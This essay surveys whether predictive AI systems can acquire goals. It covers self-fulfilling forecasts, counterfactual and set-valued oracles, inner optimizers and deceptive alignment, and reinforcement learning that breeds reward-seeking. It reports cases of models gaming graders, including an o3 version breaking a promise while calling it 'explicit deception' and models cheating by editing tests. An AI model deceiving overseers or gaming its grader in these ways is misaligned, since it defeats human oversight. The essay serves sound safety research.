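Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) presents these concerns through an office argument in which nobody has the whole answer. A company has built a machine that learns to predict almost anything. An intern points out that if the machine predicts stocks will rise, they will rise, so several predictions could be right and it will have to choose between them somehow. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only adjusts the machine's outputs toward what has already happened, and may cycle between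 predictions instead of finding a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the system to a prediction market, in which a trader can profit by causing an event that nobody else expected.

The main reply to the story is that a model fitted to a fixed record of past data cannot improve its score by changing the future. Suppose developers train a predictor on a thousand past banks, of which 300 failed. Predicting a failure probability of 0.95 for such a bank cannot start a run, because the outcome is already recorded. The average penalty is 0.63 for predicting 0.95 and 0.21 for predicting 0.30, so training moves the model toward 0.30.

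In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) defended a version of this reply and offered money for a clear account of what could still go wrong. He argued that the usual training method searches for settings that fit the existing examples, without accounting for later rounds of training. He also thought today's algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data, so a predictor might know about a machine that makes forecasts without identifying that machine as itself.

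In the comments, Lukas Finnveden traced their disagreement to how the machine would be trained. If it forecasts the real future and developers then adjust it according to what happens, its forecasts can change the data used to score it. Finnveden expected such training to favour a machine that finds self-fulfilling forecasts, at least when the training works by trying changes and keeping those that succeed. Maxwell answered that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, than the design he had in mind.

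| How the predictor learns | Can changing events improve its score? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on a fixed record of past events | No |
| Repeated retraining on new records, with each batch of outcomes treated as given | No, but the forecasts may still drift toward a self-fulfilling one |
| Trial and error, with rewards for forecasts that come true | Yes |
| Developers deploy several versions and keep the most accurate | Yes |
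| A program searches for the report with the best expected score | Yes |

Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, gave a simple model of the drift. A machine predicts one of two outcomes, A or B, at random according to how likely it thinks each is. When it predicts A, A follows 99 percent of the time. When it predicts B, B always follows. If it predicts each half the time, B happens in 50.5 percent of rounds, so the machine learns to predict B slightly more often, which makes B more common again, until it always predicts B. This happens without the machine modeling its own influence or being rewarded for it. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, likewise discusses how a machine could produce such prophecies just because it had come to believe in extremely good predictors.

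Training on a fixed record also doesn't determine what the model will do once people start to read its forecasts. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein compare a model that reports its honest estimate with one that reports whatever has the best expected score. The two give identical answers on past data, so training doesn't favour either one on accuracy. But suppose that after deployment, announcing a probability of 0.8 would make 0.8 correct, and announcing 0.3 would make 0.3 correct. The score-maximiser would say 0.8, which has the better expected score, while the honest model would have no reason to favour either. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect training to produce the honest model, because it is simpler. Both models have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to do an extra calculation that never improves its results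 in training.

The reply removes the reward for steering but does not guarantee how the trained model will behave. It also requires developers to give up useful feedback from deployment, or at least to handle it carefully. LawZero's design does this through consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues define as training in which no version of the predictor gains from the effects of its deployed answers.

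### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy that works even if the oracle is trying to get the best score it can. They made the pessimistic assumption that it is extremely intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that an automatic system can check later, such as a share price in three months.
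2. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether people will see it.
3. Usually they will. The operators first shut the oracle down with a score of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally the draw hides the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle with a proper scoring rule, and nobody reads the answer in the meantime.

The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its score is always zero when anyone reads its report. Its best report is what it expects to happen if nobody sees the report. This holds however rarely the draw hides an answer, because a low chance of being scored reduces the expected score of every report by the same factor.

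Suppose each bank has a 0.30 chance of failure when nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle then reports 0.30 for both. This is correct for the excitable bank and prevents the run. It is slightly wrong for the steadier bank, whose chance of failure rises to 0.36 once depositors read the forecast. In the river town the oracle reports 0.70, which is too high once the volunteers come out. That error is desirable because a warning is meant to tell people what will happen if they do nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts of danger. It also proposes a variant in which the answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for its calculations, so the operators never have to discard a real answer.

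Armstrong and O'Rourke tried their design on 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast of a company's profit, the profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle forecast 6. The oracle would have had to forecast 10.5 to be right. The oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but its forecasts stayed wrong when people did.

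*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) bases an objection on this. People consult an oracle to act on its answer. But the answer assumes that nobody will read it, so once they have read it, it describes a world they are not in. The objection is strong for the companies, because their investors want to know actual profits, but weak for the flood.

Keeping an answer unread is also hard. If the draw hides an important forecast, people will be tempted to ask a second oracle. The first oracle can anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking twice for this reason, but no single operator can enforce the rule on everyone. Hudson and Treutlein imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of computer chips. Each oracle ignores its own effect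 but allows for the other's, and only fixed points are stable forecasts for both. For the excitable bank, two such oracles could both forecast 0.95.

The design also limits the oracle's training. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The operators must choose questions whose answers a machine can check without anyone seeing them. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, they would have to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

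Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe ones. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but it could still start a bank run by choosing "the bank will fail" over "the bank will survive." Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking such an oracle questions where predicting an outcome can make it likely.

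### Making predictors compete

A forecast changes events by changing what people do. They could therefore ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. But the predictor can then influence which action they choose. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that shows this.

Suppose the river town stays dry with probability 0.5 if the council orders sandbags and 0.25 if it does nothing. The council will take whichever option has the better forecast, and the predictor gets the logarithmic score for that option. If the predictor is honest, the council orders sandbags, and the expected penalty is 0.69. If the predictor falsely gives sandbags only a 0.2 chance of success, the council does nothing, and the expected penalty falls to 0.56, because a probable flood is easier to predict than one with even odds. Nobody discovers the lie because the council never tries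 the sandbags. Othman and Sandholm proved that with one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid this problem if the council always takes the option with the best forecast.

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more predictors and score each by how much it beats the others. With two predictors, each one's score is its own result minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero. A more predictable world improves both results equally, which leaves both scores unchanged. For each option, the council believes whichever forecast is more favourable.

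Suppose both predictors tell the lie about sandbags, so they tie and each scores zero. If one of them switches to the truth, the council sees a forecast of 0.5 and orders sandbags. The honest predictor's expected penalty is now 0.69 and the liar's is 0.92, so the honest one wins by 0.22 and the joint lie isn't stable. Exaggeration also fails, because the council would take the exaggerated option and the rival could win by being accurate about it. In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the council takes its best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

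Hudson also ran a newer experiment on learned steering, in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing a simulated user's choice. Without a remedy, the models became the most accurate about whichever action the user took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The user's results stopped improving at the same time. Under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results improved. In models that had already learned to steer, zero-sum training between two differing predictions from the same model removed the steering faster than taking away the reward for it.

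The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. A predictor that knew much more than its rival about a particular option could expect to win whenever the council took that option, so it would have a reason to make the option look attractive. Hudson's experiment included differing predictions and showed no such dishonesty, but it was small, and the theory for unequal knowledge is unfinished.

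The list of options may also leave out part of the reaction to a prediction. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. A professor who is told they won't enjoy lunch might order something cheap, which could make the prediction come true. More detailed options reduce this problem, and Hudson shows how to search a long list efficiently. For the bank, though, a complete list would have to cover what thousands of depositors might do, and no single person chooses among those possibilities.

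*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by studying forecasts that condition on observed facts. If the outcome, given those facts, no longer depends on the forecast, a correct forecast exists again, but ordinary proper scoring rules still generally fail to elicit it. One of the paper's two fixes aligns the forecaster's score with the interests of the people who use the forecast, but it works only for certain causal structures. The other scores a forecast by an estimate of how far it is from the outcomes it causes.

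### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that answers influence people and tries instead to remove the oracle's choice between answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Each of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would be correct if the oracle announced it, though 0.8 is unstable because announcing a slightly different number would push events away from it. By picking any of the three, the oracle would make a decision about the founder's future, and her question gives it no basis for that decision. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that people fix in advance.

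Requiring the result of announcing a set to lie somewhere in that set is not enough. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but that set is useless because it rules nothing out.

Heitzig's stricter rule allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who hears "between 0.1 and 0.4" may act as if the answer were 0.2. The reported set therefore has to contain every probability that could result from acting on any part of it, and nothing else. Many sets may satisfy this condition, and the oracle reports the smallest. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest one exists, because adding numbers to a set can only add to the possible reactions.

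The oracle can build this set from the bottom up. It starts with the start-up's chance of success if the oracle refuses to answer, which Heitzig puts at 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would discourage people and lower the chance to about 0.31. Announcing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and further steps approach 0.1. The oracle also has to include the chances that would result from announcing combinations of these numbers. The resulting set covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. If the answer has to be an unbroken interval, it becomes 0.1 to 0.4, which runs from the self-fulfilling forecast that the steps approach to the chance of success without an answer.

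For the excitable bank, the rule gives a single answer, 0.30, because that is the chance of failure both when the oracle is silent and when it announces 0.30. The rule therefore avoids the run without any judgement about whether the bank deserves to survive. But the answer depends heavily on what happens when the oracle says nothing. If depositors took its silence as a sign of trouble and panicked, the same rule would give 0.95.

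The start-up's set has the same weakness, since it leaves out the hopeful forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 only because 0.4 lies below the tipping point. Heitzig offers an alternative rule that includes every self-fulfilling number, which gives 0.1 to 0.9. This treats the possible futures evenly but gives the founder very little information. He calls the choice between the two rules a real modelling decision. People would make that choice in advance, so the oracle would have no discretion, but the choice would still affect what happens to the company. An answer of 0.1 to 0.4 may well scare off investors who would have stayed after hearing 0.1 to 0.9.

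To build such an oracle, developers would train a network to predict how people would react to each possible answer, and a separate program would use those predictions to find the set. The network's score would depend only on its accuracy, provided that no training signal reached it through the program's choice of set. The calculation depends on what would happen after every possible answer, but each question produces only one announcement and one outcome. Heitzig leaves open how the network would learn about answers that nobody ever gives, and he hasn't tested the design on a trained system.

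## How a system trained only to predict could acquire goals

Training a predictor on a fixed record of past events doesn't reward it for changing what happens. It might still acquire goals, because predicting well involves work that resembles pursuing them. A predictor has to select what to compute, and training may produce a planner inside it that nobody designed. The predictor also has to imitate people who have goals.

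### Choosing what to think about

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an oracle must have goals to do the work of producing an answer. A person who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, but they wanted to answer, had bought a watch, and had learned as an infant to turn their head. An oracle also has to plan how to gather knowledge, pick out what matters in its data, and choose efficient ways to solve problems. Yudkowsky assumed that it would have to improve its own code as well. Very few arrangements of a computer's memory would produce superintelligent answers, so he thought a powerful process must steer the machine toward one of them. He concluded that the oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think".

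In a 2011 forum discussion, one reader replied with the example of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting the next bit (a 0 or a 1) in a sequence. It uses every computer program that would have produced the sequence so far, and gives each a weight that halves with each extra bit of program length. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the total weight held by programs that output 1 next.

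Suppose only two programs fit the sequence. One is 10 bits long and continues with a 1, and the other is 12 bits long and continues with a 0. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 0.8. No computer can carry out the full method, which involves infinitely many programs. But the reader argued that if a box somehow printed the correct probabilities, it would not try to manipulate its operator, because the formula alone would determine every number it printed.

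This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy requires a goal, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's point about thinking. A real predictor has to decide what to think about, whereas the ideal box doesn't because it has unlimited computing power.

Suppose the river town's forecasting software has one spare hour of computer time. Rerunning its rainfall model would lower its expected Brier penalty by 0.01, and rerunning its snow model would lower it by 0.03, so it reruns the snow model. The software is now ranking computations by how much they lower its expected penalty, which is a sort of goal, but it doesn't rank a dry town above a flooded one.

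A third option would be to persuade the dam operator to hold the river at a constant level, which would make the river much easier to predict and lower the penalty by 0.15. The software can't take this option if it can choose only between the two models, but if it can choose any action it can describe, the same ranking selects it. A system's goal about its own computation therefore extends to the world when its options include acting on the world and its score counts improvements that come from changing the event. The reader in 2011 made a similar point about chess. A program that searches through chess positions won't hit its opponent with a rook, however strongly it is "trying" to win, because its only options are moves.

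Chess programs have for decades chosen which lines of play to examine more deeply, so goals about what to compute certainly exist. Whether a system would go on to acquire goals about the world is less certain and depends on how it generalises. A predictor makes many choices about what to attend to and what to compute next, and training shapes all of them to improve accuracy. If it later became able to affect the computer it runs on, it might use that ability to improve accuracy too, or it might not use it at all, since its training involved no such actions. An engineer could check the list of options in ordinary software, but a neural network has no such written list.

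The fact that a good predictor is unlikely to arise by chance doesn't show that it has goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably holds water in without searching for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. In the same way, a predictor's unlikely arrangement shows that some process selected it. That process may have been training, which can end before anyone asks the predictor a question.

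### A planner that nobody designed

Training could also produce a network that does its own searching. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its error. Developers choose the measure of error but not the method the network learns. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A network like this that arises from training is an *inner optimizer* (they call it a "mesa-optimizer").

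An inner optimizer's objective can differ from the one its developers used to train it. In an example from the paper, developers reward a system for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. The system might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both goals score perfectly in training, and the difference appears only when the system enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

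Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might favour a planner. One is variety. Training can spend its effort on ready-made habits for each kind of task, or on a general planner that works out each task when it comes up. They measure the effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of possible strategies still under consideration. If training can supply P bits in total, there are N unrelated kinds of task, and it costs f(x) bits to build a planner that does x bits of searching on each task, then every task receives

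(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimization. For example, suppose training supplies 1,000 bits and a planner that does 50 bits of searching costs 500 to build.

| Kinds of task | Bits per task with habits only | Bits per task with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50.5 |

Habits do better than a planner only when there are few kinds of task, because with many kinds each habit gets almost no training, while the planner is just as useful on every task. A predictor that answers questions about everything from rivers to court cases would be far down this table, where the number of kinds of task is large.

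The other reason is that training tends to favour simple solutions. A short program that can solve any maze takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze, so training might find the program even if the training data contain only one maze.

However, a planner takes longer to produce an answer, so limits on running time favour habits. A planner may also be hard to produce by gradient descent, because gradient descent makes small improvements and a partly formed planner may be no better than none. Hubinger and colleagues presented their formula as a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and wrote that the conditions that produce inner optimizers were very poorly understood.

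A planner inside a predictor also need not have any goal about the world. Suppose a network learns to predict the moves in recorded games between chess masters. It might do this by searching for strong moves, as the players did. That search aims to win an imaginary game, and the network has no preference about who won the real one. Researchers have since found signs of this kind of look-ahead inside a chess-playing network. This supports the claim that training can produce search that nobody programmed, but it isn't evidence that networks search for ways to influence people.

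A planner with a goal about the world could predict accurately during training only because doing so helps it achieve that goal later. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. In 2019 they considered it one of the most dangerous possibilities, but wrote that the systems of the time certainly did not produce dangerous inner optimizers.

A common reply is that gradient descent would remove such a planner before it became effective. Suppose a flood forecaster contains a crude planner that chooses forecasts to get people to evacuate. When it classifies a question as real, meaning that the town will read the answer, it reports 0.9 instead of its actual estimate of 0.7. During training it should always report 0.7, but it misclassifies one training question in a hundred as real. Each error adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty, or 0.0004 per question on average. This increase is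 small, but exaggerating has no offsetting benefit on a fixed record, so training keeps weakening whatever caused it.

Training could remove the penalty either by weakening the planning or by making the planner better at recognising training questions. People who make this reply think that weakening the planning is much easier, because the alternative requires the network to plan and also to plan how to avoid detection. Their opponents answer that a planner might be harmless while it is weak, simply because it finds no way to affect anything, and might become deceptive only once it is capable enough to avoid mistakes. Such a planner would never incur the 0.0004 penalty, so training would have nothing to correct.

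A deceptive planner could predict perfectly in training, but so could a network that crashes on its first real question. Training wouldn't correct that fault either, yet nobody expects a network to crash just because training wouldn't prevent it. Defenders of the reply can fairly ask why training would produce deceptive planning rather than some other hidden behaviour that doesn't affect training performance. One possible answer is that a general planner with some goal is a compact way to predict well. LawZero has a formal argument that dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the data. Without such an argument, the reply makes deceptive planners less likely but doesn't rule them out.

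### Agents inside the hypotheses

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that even the ideal box might give answers that serve someone's goals. Solomonoff induction considers every program, including some fairly short ones that simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules, shows how much complexity a short program can produce. Some of these simulated universes might contain intelligent beings, who might work out that somebody elsewhere is using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later explanation of the argument, adds that such beings would have a reason to alter their own universe to change the predictions.

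Suppose the box predicts what a camera above the river will record. One program simulates our universe and reads off the camera's images. Another simulates a universe whose inhabitants copy those images into some prominent place, where the program reads them. Both programs fit the record equally well. On the night of an important decision, the inhabitants write a false image that leads the people using the box to do what the inhabitants want.

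The effect depends on the lengths of the two programs. If the inhabitants' program is 10 bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the honest program's weight and can shift a forecast by no more than about 0.001. If it is 10 bits shorter, it has about a thousand times the weight and controls the forecast almost completely. Christiano thought the inhabitants' program could well be shorter. The honest program has to specify which device in our universe supplies the data, and a particular camera is hard to specify in terms of physics. The inhabitants can choose a place in their own universe that is easy to specify.

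Critics reply that the inhabitants have a similar problem, because they have to work out which of an enormous number of possible sequences somebody is predicting. Dividing their influence equally among 1,000 candidates has the same effect as making their program about 10 bits longer. Defenders of the argument answer that the inhabitants can concentrate on sequences that matter for important decisions, which may narrow the field using fewer bits than the honest program needs to describe the camera. Both sides agree that the outcome depends on the exact number of bits, which nobody knows. The numbers also change with the programming language used to measure length, and Solomonoff induction doesn't specify one.

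A deliberately false prediction lowers a program's weight only after the event, when the decision has already been made. If the inhabitants' program gave a probability of 0.01 to what happened and the honest program gave it 0.5, the honest program's weight relative to the other rises by a factor of 50. That is enough to discredit the inhabitants' program if the two started with equal weight.

No one could observe this effect, because nobody can run Solomonoff induction. A practical predictor with limited computing power couldn't simulate a universe full of scheming inhabitants, and gradient descent doesn't check every possible program. The argument is therefore a poor guide to what a real network will do. But it does undermine the inference that if a predictor has no goals, its answers serve nobody's goals, even when the predictor has unlimited computing power and makes no mathematical errors.

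### Predicting people who want things

A language model can produce text that serves a goal by imitating people, and this requires no exotic assumptions. People write most text to achieve something. To continue a half-finished letter from a dam operator to a safety inspector, the model has to estimate what the operator wants. The most probable next sentence may be a lie about the state of the spillway, and the model can predict the lie without having any goal of its own.

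A system built on a predictor can behave as if it had goals when people use its predictions as actions. Suppose a short program uses the model to predict what the operator would do next, then carries out that action at the dam. The operator wants to open the spillway, so the model predicts that she will pull the left lever, and the program pulls it. If the prompt then mentions that engineers have swapped the two levers, an accurate model predicts that she will pull the right one. The output changes because the effects of the levers have changed, and Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation to identify agents. The model and the program together behave as if they had the operator's goal, and they will also reproduce her instrumental goals, such as keeping the inspector away from the dam.

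Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training a system to imitate people might also produce an inner optimizer. People often plan, so a system that predicts them has to reason about planning, and it may be able to use the same machinery to make its own plans. Predicting a human decision might even require running a process similar to human judgement, including motives.

Unlike a person's goals, the goals that a model imitates depend on the context. If the prompt begins with the inspector's name instead of the operator's, the same model will produce an equally determined search for the truth. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a language model as playing a role, and they illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start, but a model may not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the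 model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

A role can still have a definite basis inside the network. OpenAI found that models can start to act like different "personas" depending on what they are trained on. When it trained a model to give wrong answers in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, the model could start to misbehave in many unrelated areas. OpenAI traced this to a pattern of internal activity that the model had learned from descriptions of bad behaviour. Directly strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses the word "motivations" for internal features like this, which describe the supposed writer of a text more than the situation, and stresses that the word does not imply felt desires. Anthropic also found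 internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what a language model does.

A predictor may also have to imitate other AI systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which Hubinger and other researchers published in 2023, considers how to get useful work from a model that only predicts. For instance, someone might ask it to continue a document headed as a scientific paper from 2040. By then many papers may be written by AI systems, some of which may have harmful goals that they conceal. If the model puts the chance that such a system wrote the paper at 5 percent, and people use the model to generate many papers, about one in twenty will read as such a system would have written it, even though the model is only predicting. One remedy is to word the request so that a human author is much more likely, for example by giving an earlier date.

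Anyone can observe the basic form of this route by asking a language model to write as a character with a goal. It is less clear how far such goals extend in a model trained only to predict. OpenAI's experiment involved further training, so it isn't enough to answer that question. Suitable models are also becoming harder to find. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on current training methods, Lambert (2026) says that after the first stage, developers now train models on text that includes worked reasoning. He considers it unclear whether a "true base model", with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists.

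### What reinforcement learning adds

The final stage of training today is usually reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks. The grader is often a program, such as one that runs tests on computer code. According to Lambert, this stage now uses more computing power on balance than the earlier training on prediction, and developers draw on about a million practice environments. Beam, a recent model, trained on prediction for under four weeks with 6,144 processors, then on reinforcement learning for four weeks with about 10,500.

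Unlike training on a fixed record, reinforcement learning rewards outputs for their effects. It always rewards outputs that make a good impression on the grader.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measured how strongly models respond to what their grader rewards. A model that does what its users want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards as long as users and grader agree, so the researchers made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party liked and never showed an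 AI system acting on it.

The researchers had to give the grader and the users opposite preferences. In early tests, they changed only one party's preference, and the models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please its users. When the preferences are opposite, the model's style can match only one of them.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, since it already favoured the grader before they trained it.

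They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the models' choices changed comparatively little between versions. The run had made the models more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

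Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the two were reversed.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty |
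|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late version wrote that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure and reasoned that the grader would run tests. It then wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." A second honesty test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

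The late version therefore prefers whatever it believes the grader rewards. The method doesn't show whether the model treats a high score as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on tasks where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding feature, the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned this cheating, which suggests that the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

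### Why general strategies spread

A tendency to seek reward is useful on almost any graded task, which may explain why training strengthens it. *Physics of RL*, an essay that explores this idea with a toy model, divides a system's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Whichever kind scores better becomes more common.

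Small advantages compound quickly under this kind of selection. Suppose reasoning about the grader succeeds 60 percent of the time and task-specific skill succeeds 50 percent of the time. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach by its success rate, the ratio of grader-reasoning to task-specific skill grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. Starting from 1 percent of attempts, grader-reasoning would reach about half of them after 25 rounds.

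In practice, the specific skills improve too. On a single task, they may catch up before reasoning about the grader becomes dominant, in which case the model never becomes a reward-seeker. With a thousand tasks, each specific skill gets only a thousandth of the practice, while practice in working out what a grader rewards may carry over between tasks. *Physics of RL* concludes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely if the tendency starts with an advantage and transfers at least as well as the other skills. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that varied tasks favour planners, which also use a general method.

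The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is also thinking about its grader. One reader pointed out that reward-seeking isn't the only thing that is useful across many tasks, since arithmetic is too.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of the framework on real training runs. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. If so, training a model in a wide range of environments, such as a million of them, makes it more likely to seek reward as well as more useful.

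Training in prediction is at least as varied, so variety alone can't be the cause. Prediction is trained on a fixed record with no grader, so variety may favour a general planner, but not one that gains from pleasing somebody.

Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of a single reinforcement learning run but did not test a version of o3 from before it began, so their comparison between prediction and reinforcement learning is indirect. Even the early version broke more promises when the grader rewarded finished tasks, and we can't tell from the experiments how much of that tendency existed before reinforcement learning. Most of the tasks were also short. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

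Olmo 3, an open model, allows a more direct comparison because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 for a course project. The effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning may produce reward-seeking only under some conditions, such as longer or more varied training, or the method may have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the results became reliable, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work.

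## Whether rational ability needs emotional drives

Some people doubt that a capable predictor could lack preferences, because people whose emotions have been dulled by brain damage often make ruinous decisions even when their intelligence remains high. If good reasoning depends on emotion, a very capable predictor would have to contain something like emotional drives, whatever its designers intended.

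This inference combines three claims: that reasoning needs something to set its goals, that it needs something to direct attention, and that the reasoner has to feel something. The first two can be true without the third. A thermostat's dial sets a goal and a smoke alarm directs people's attention, but neither device feels anything.

It also matters whether someone is reasoning about what is true or about what to do. In the flood example, the hydrologist works out whether the town will flood, and the dam operator decides whether to open the spillway. A predictor needs only the hydrologist's skill, so evidence about people who decide badly is relevant to it only if those people also become worse at working out what is true.

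### Hume on belief and desire

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic argument that reasoning can't supply its own ends in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, which he began publishing in 1739. Hume argued that abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic, doesn't move anyone by itself. A merchant, for example, adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. The other kind of reasoning Hume considered, about causes and effects, tells people how to get what they want and avoid what they dislike. But learning that a cause and an effect are connected gives no motive to someone who is indifferent to both.

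Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He accepted that a preference can therefore be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. On his view, a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger has made no error of reasoning.

Hume's "passions" include much more than strong emotion. He described calm passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, which people notice more through their effects than through any feeling. Because these passions cause no disturbance, people often mistake them for reason. His theory therefore requires a desire behind every action, but the person may barely feel that desire.

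According to what philosophers now call the *Humean theory of motivation*, belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes this as probably still the dominant view. In one of the entry's examples, believing that an antibiotic will cure a certain infection does not by itself motivate anyone to take the drug.

If Hume was right, a system with only beliefs could know everything about the dam, the river and the people downstream and still have no motive to open the spillway or keep it shut. His theory is the best philosophical support for the idea of a predictor without preferences, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network has only beliefs.

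### Direction of fit

Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) is the best-known modern defence of Hume's view. It argues that beliefs and desires have different *directions of fit*, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man wrote "butter" on his list but picked up margarine, he should change what is in the basket. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man picked up margarine, the detective should change the notes. A desire is like the shopping list, because the world has to change to match it, and a belief is like the detective's notes, because it has to match the world.

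Smith turned the metaphor into a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. When a dam operator sees that a gate is open, any belief that it is shut tends to disappear, but a desire for it to be shut tends to last and disposes her to shut it.

*Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich, 2009) sets out the argument that Smith built on this difference. Having a reason that moves you involves having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Desires are the only such states, so nobody is moved to act without a desire.

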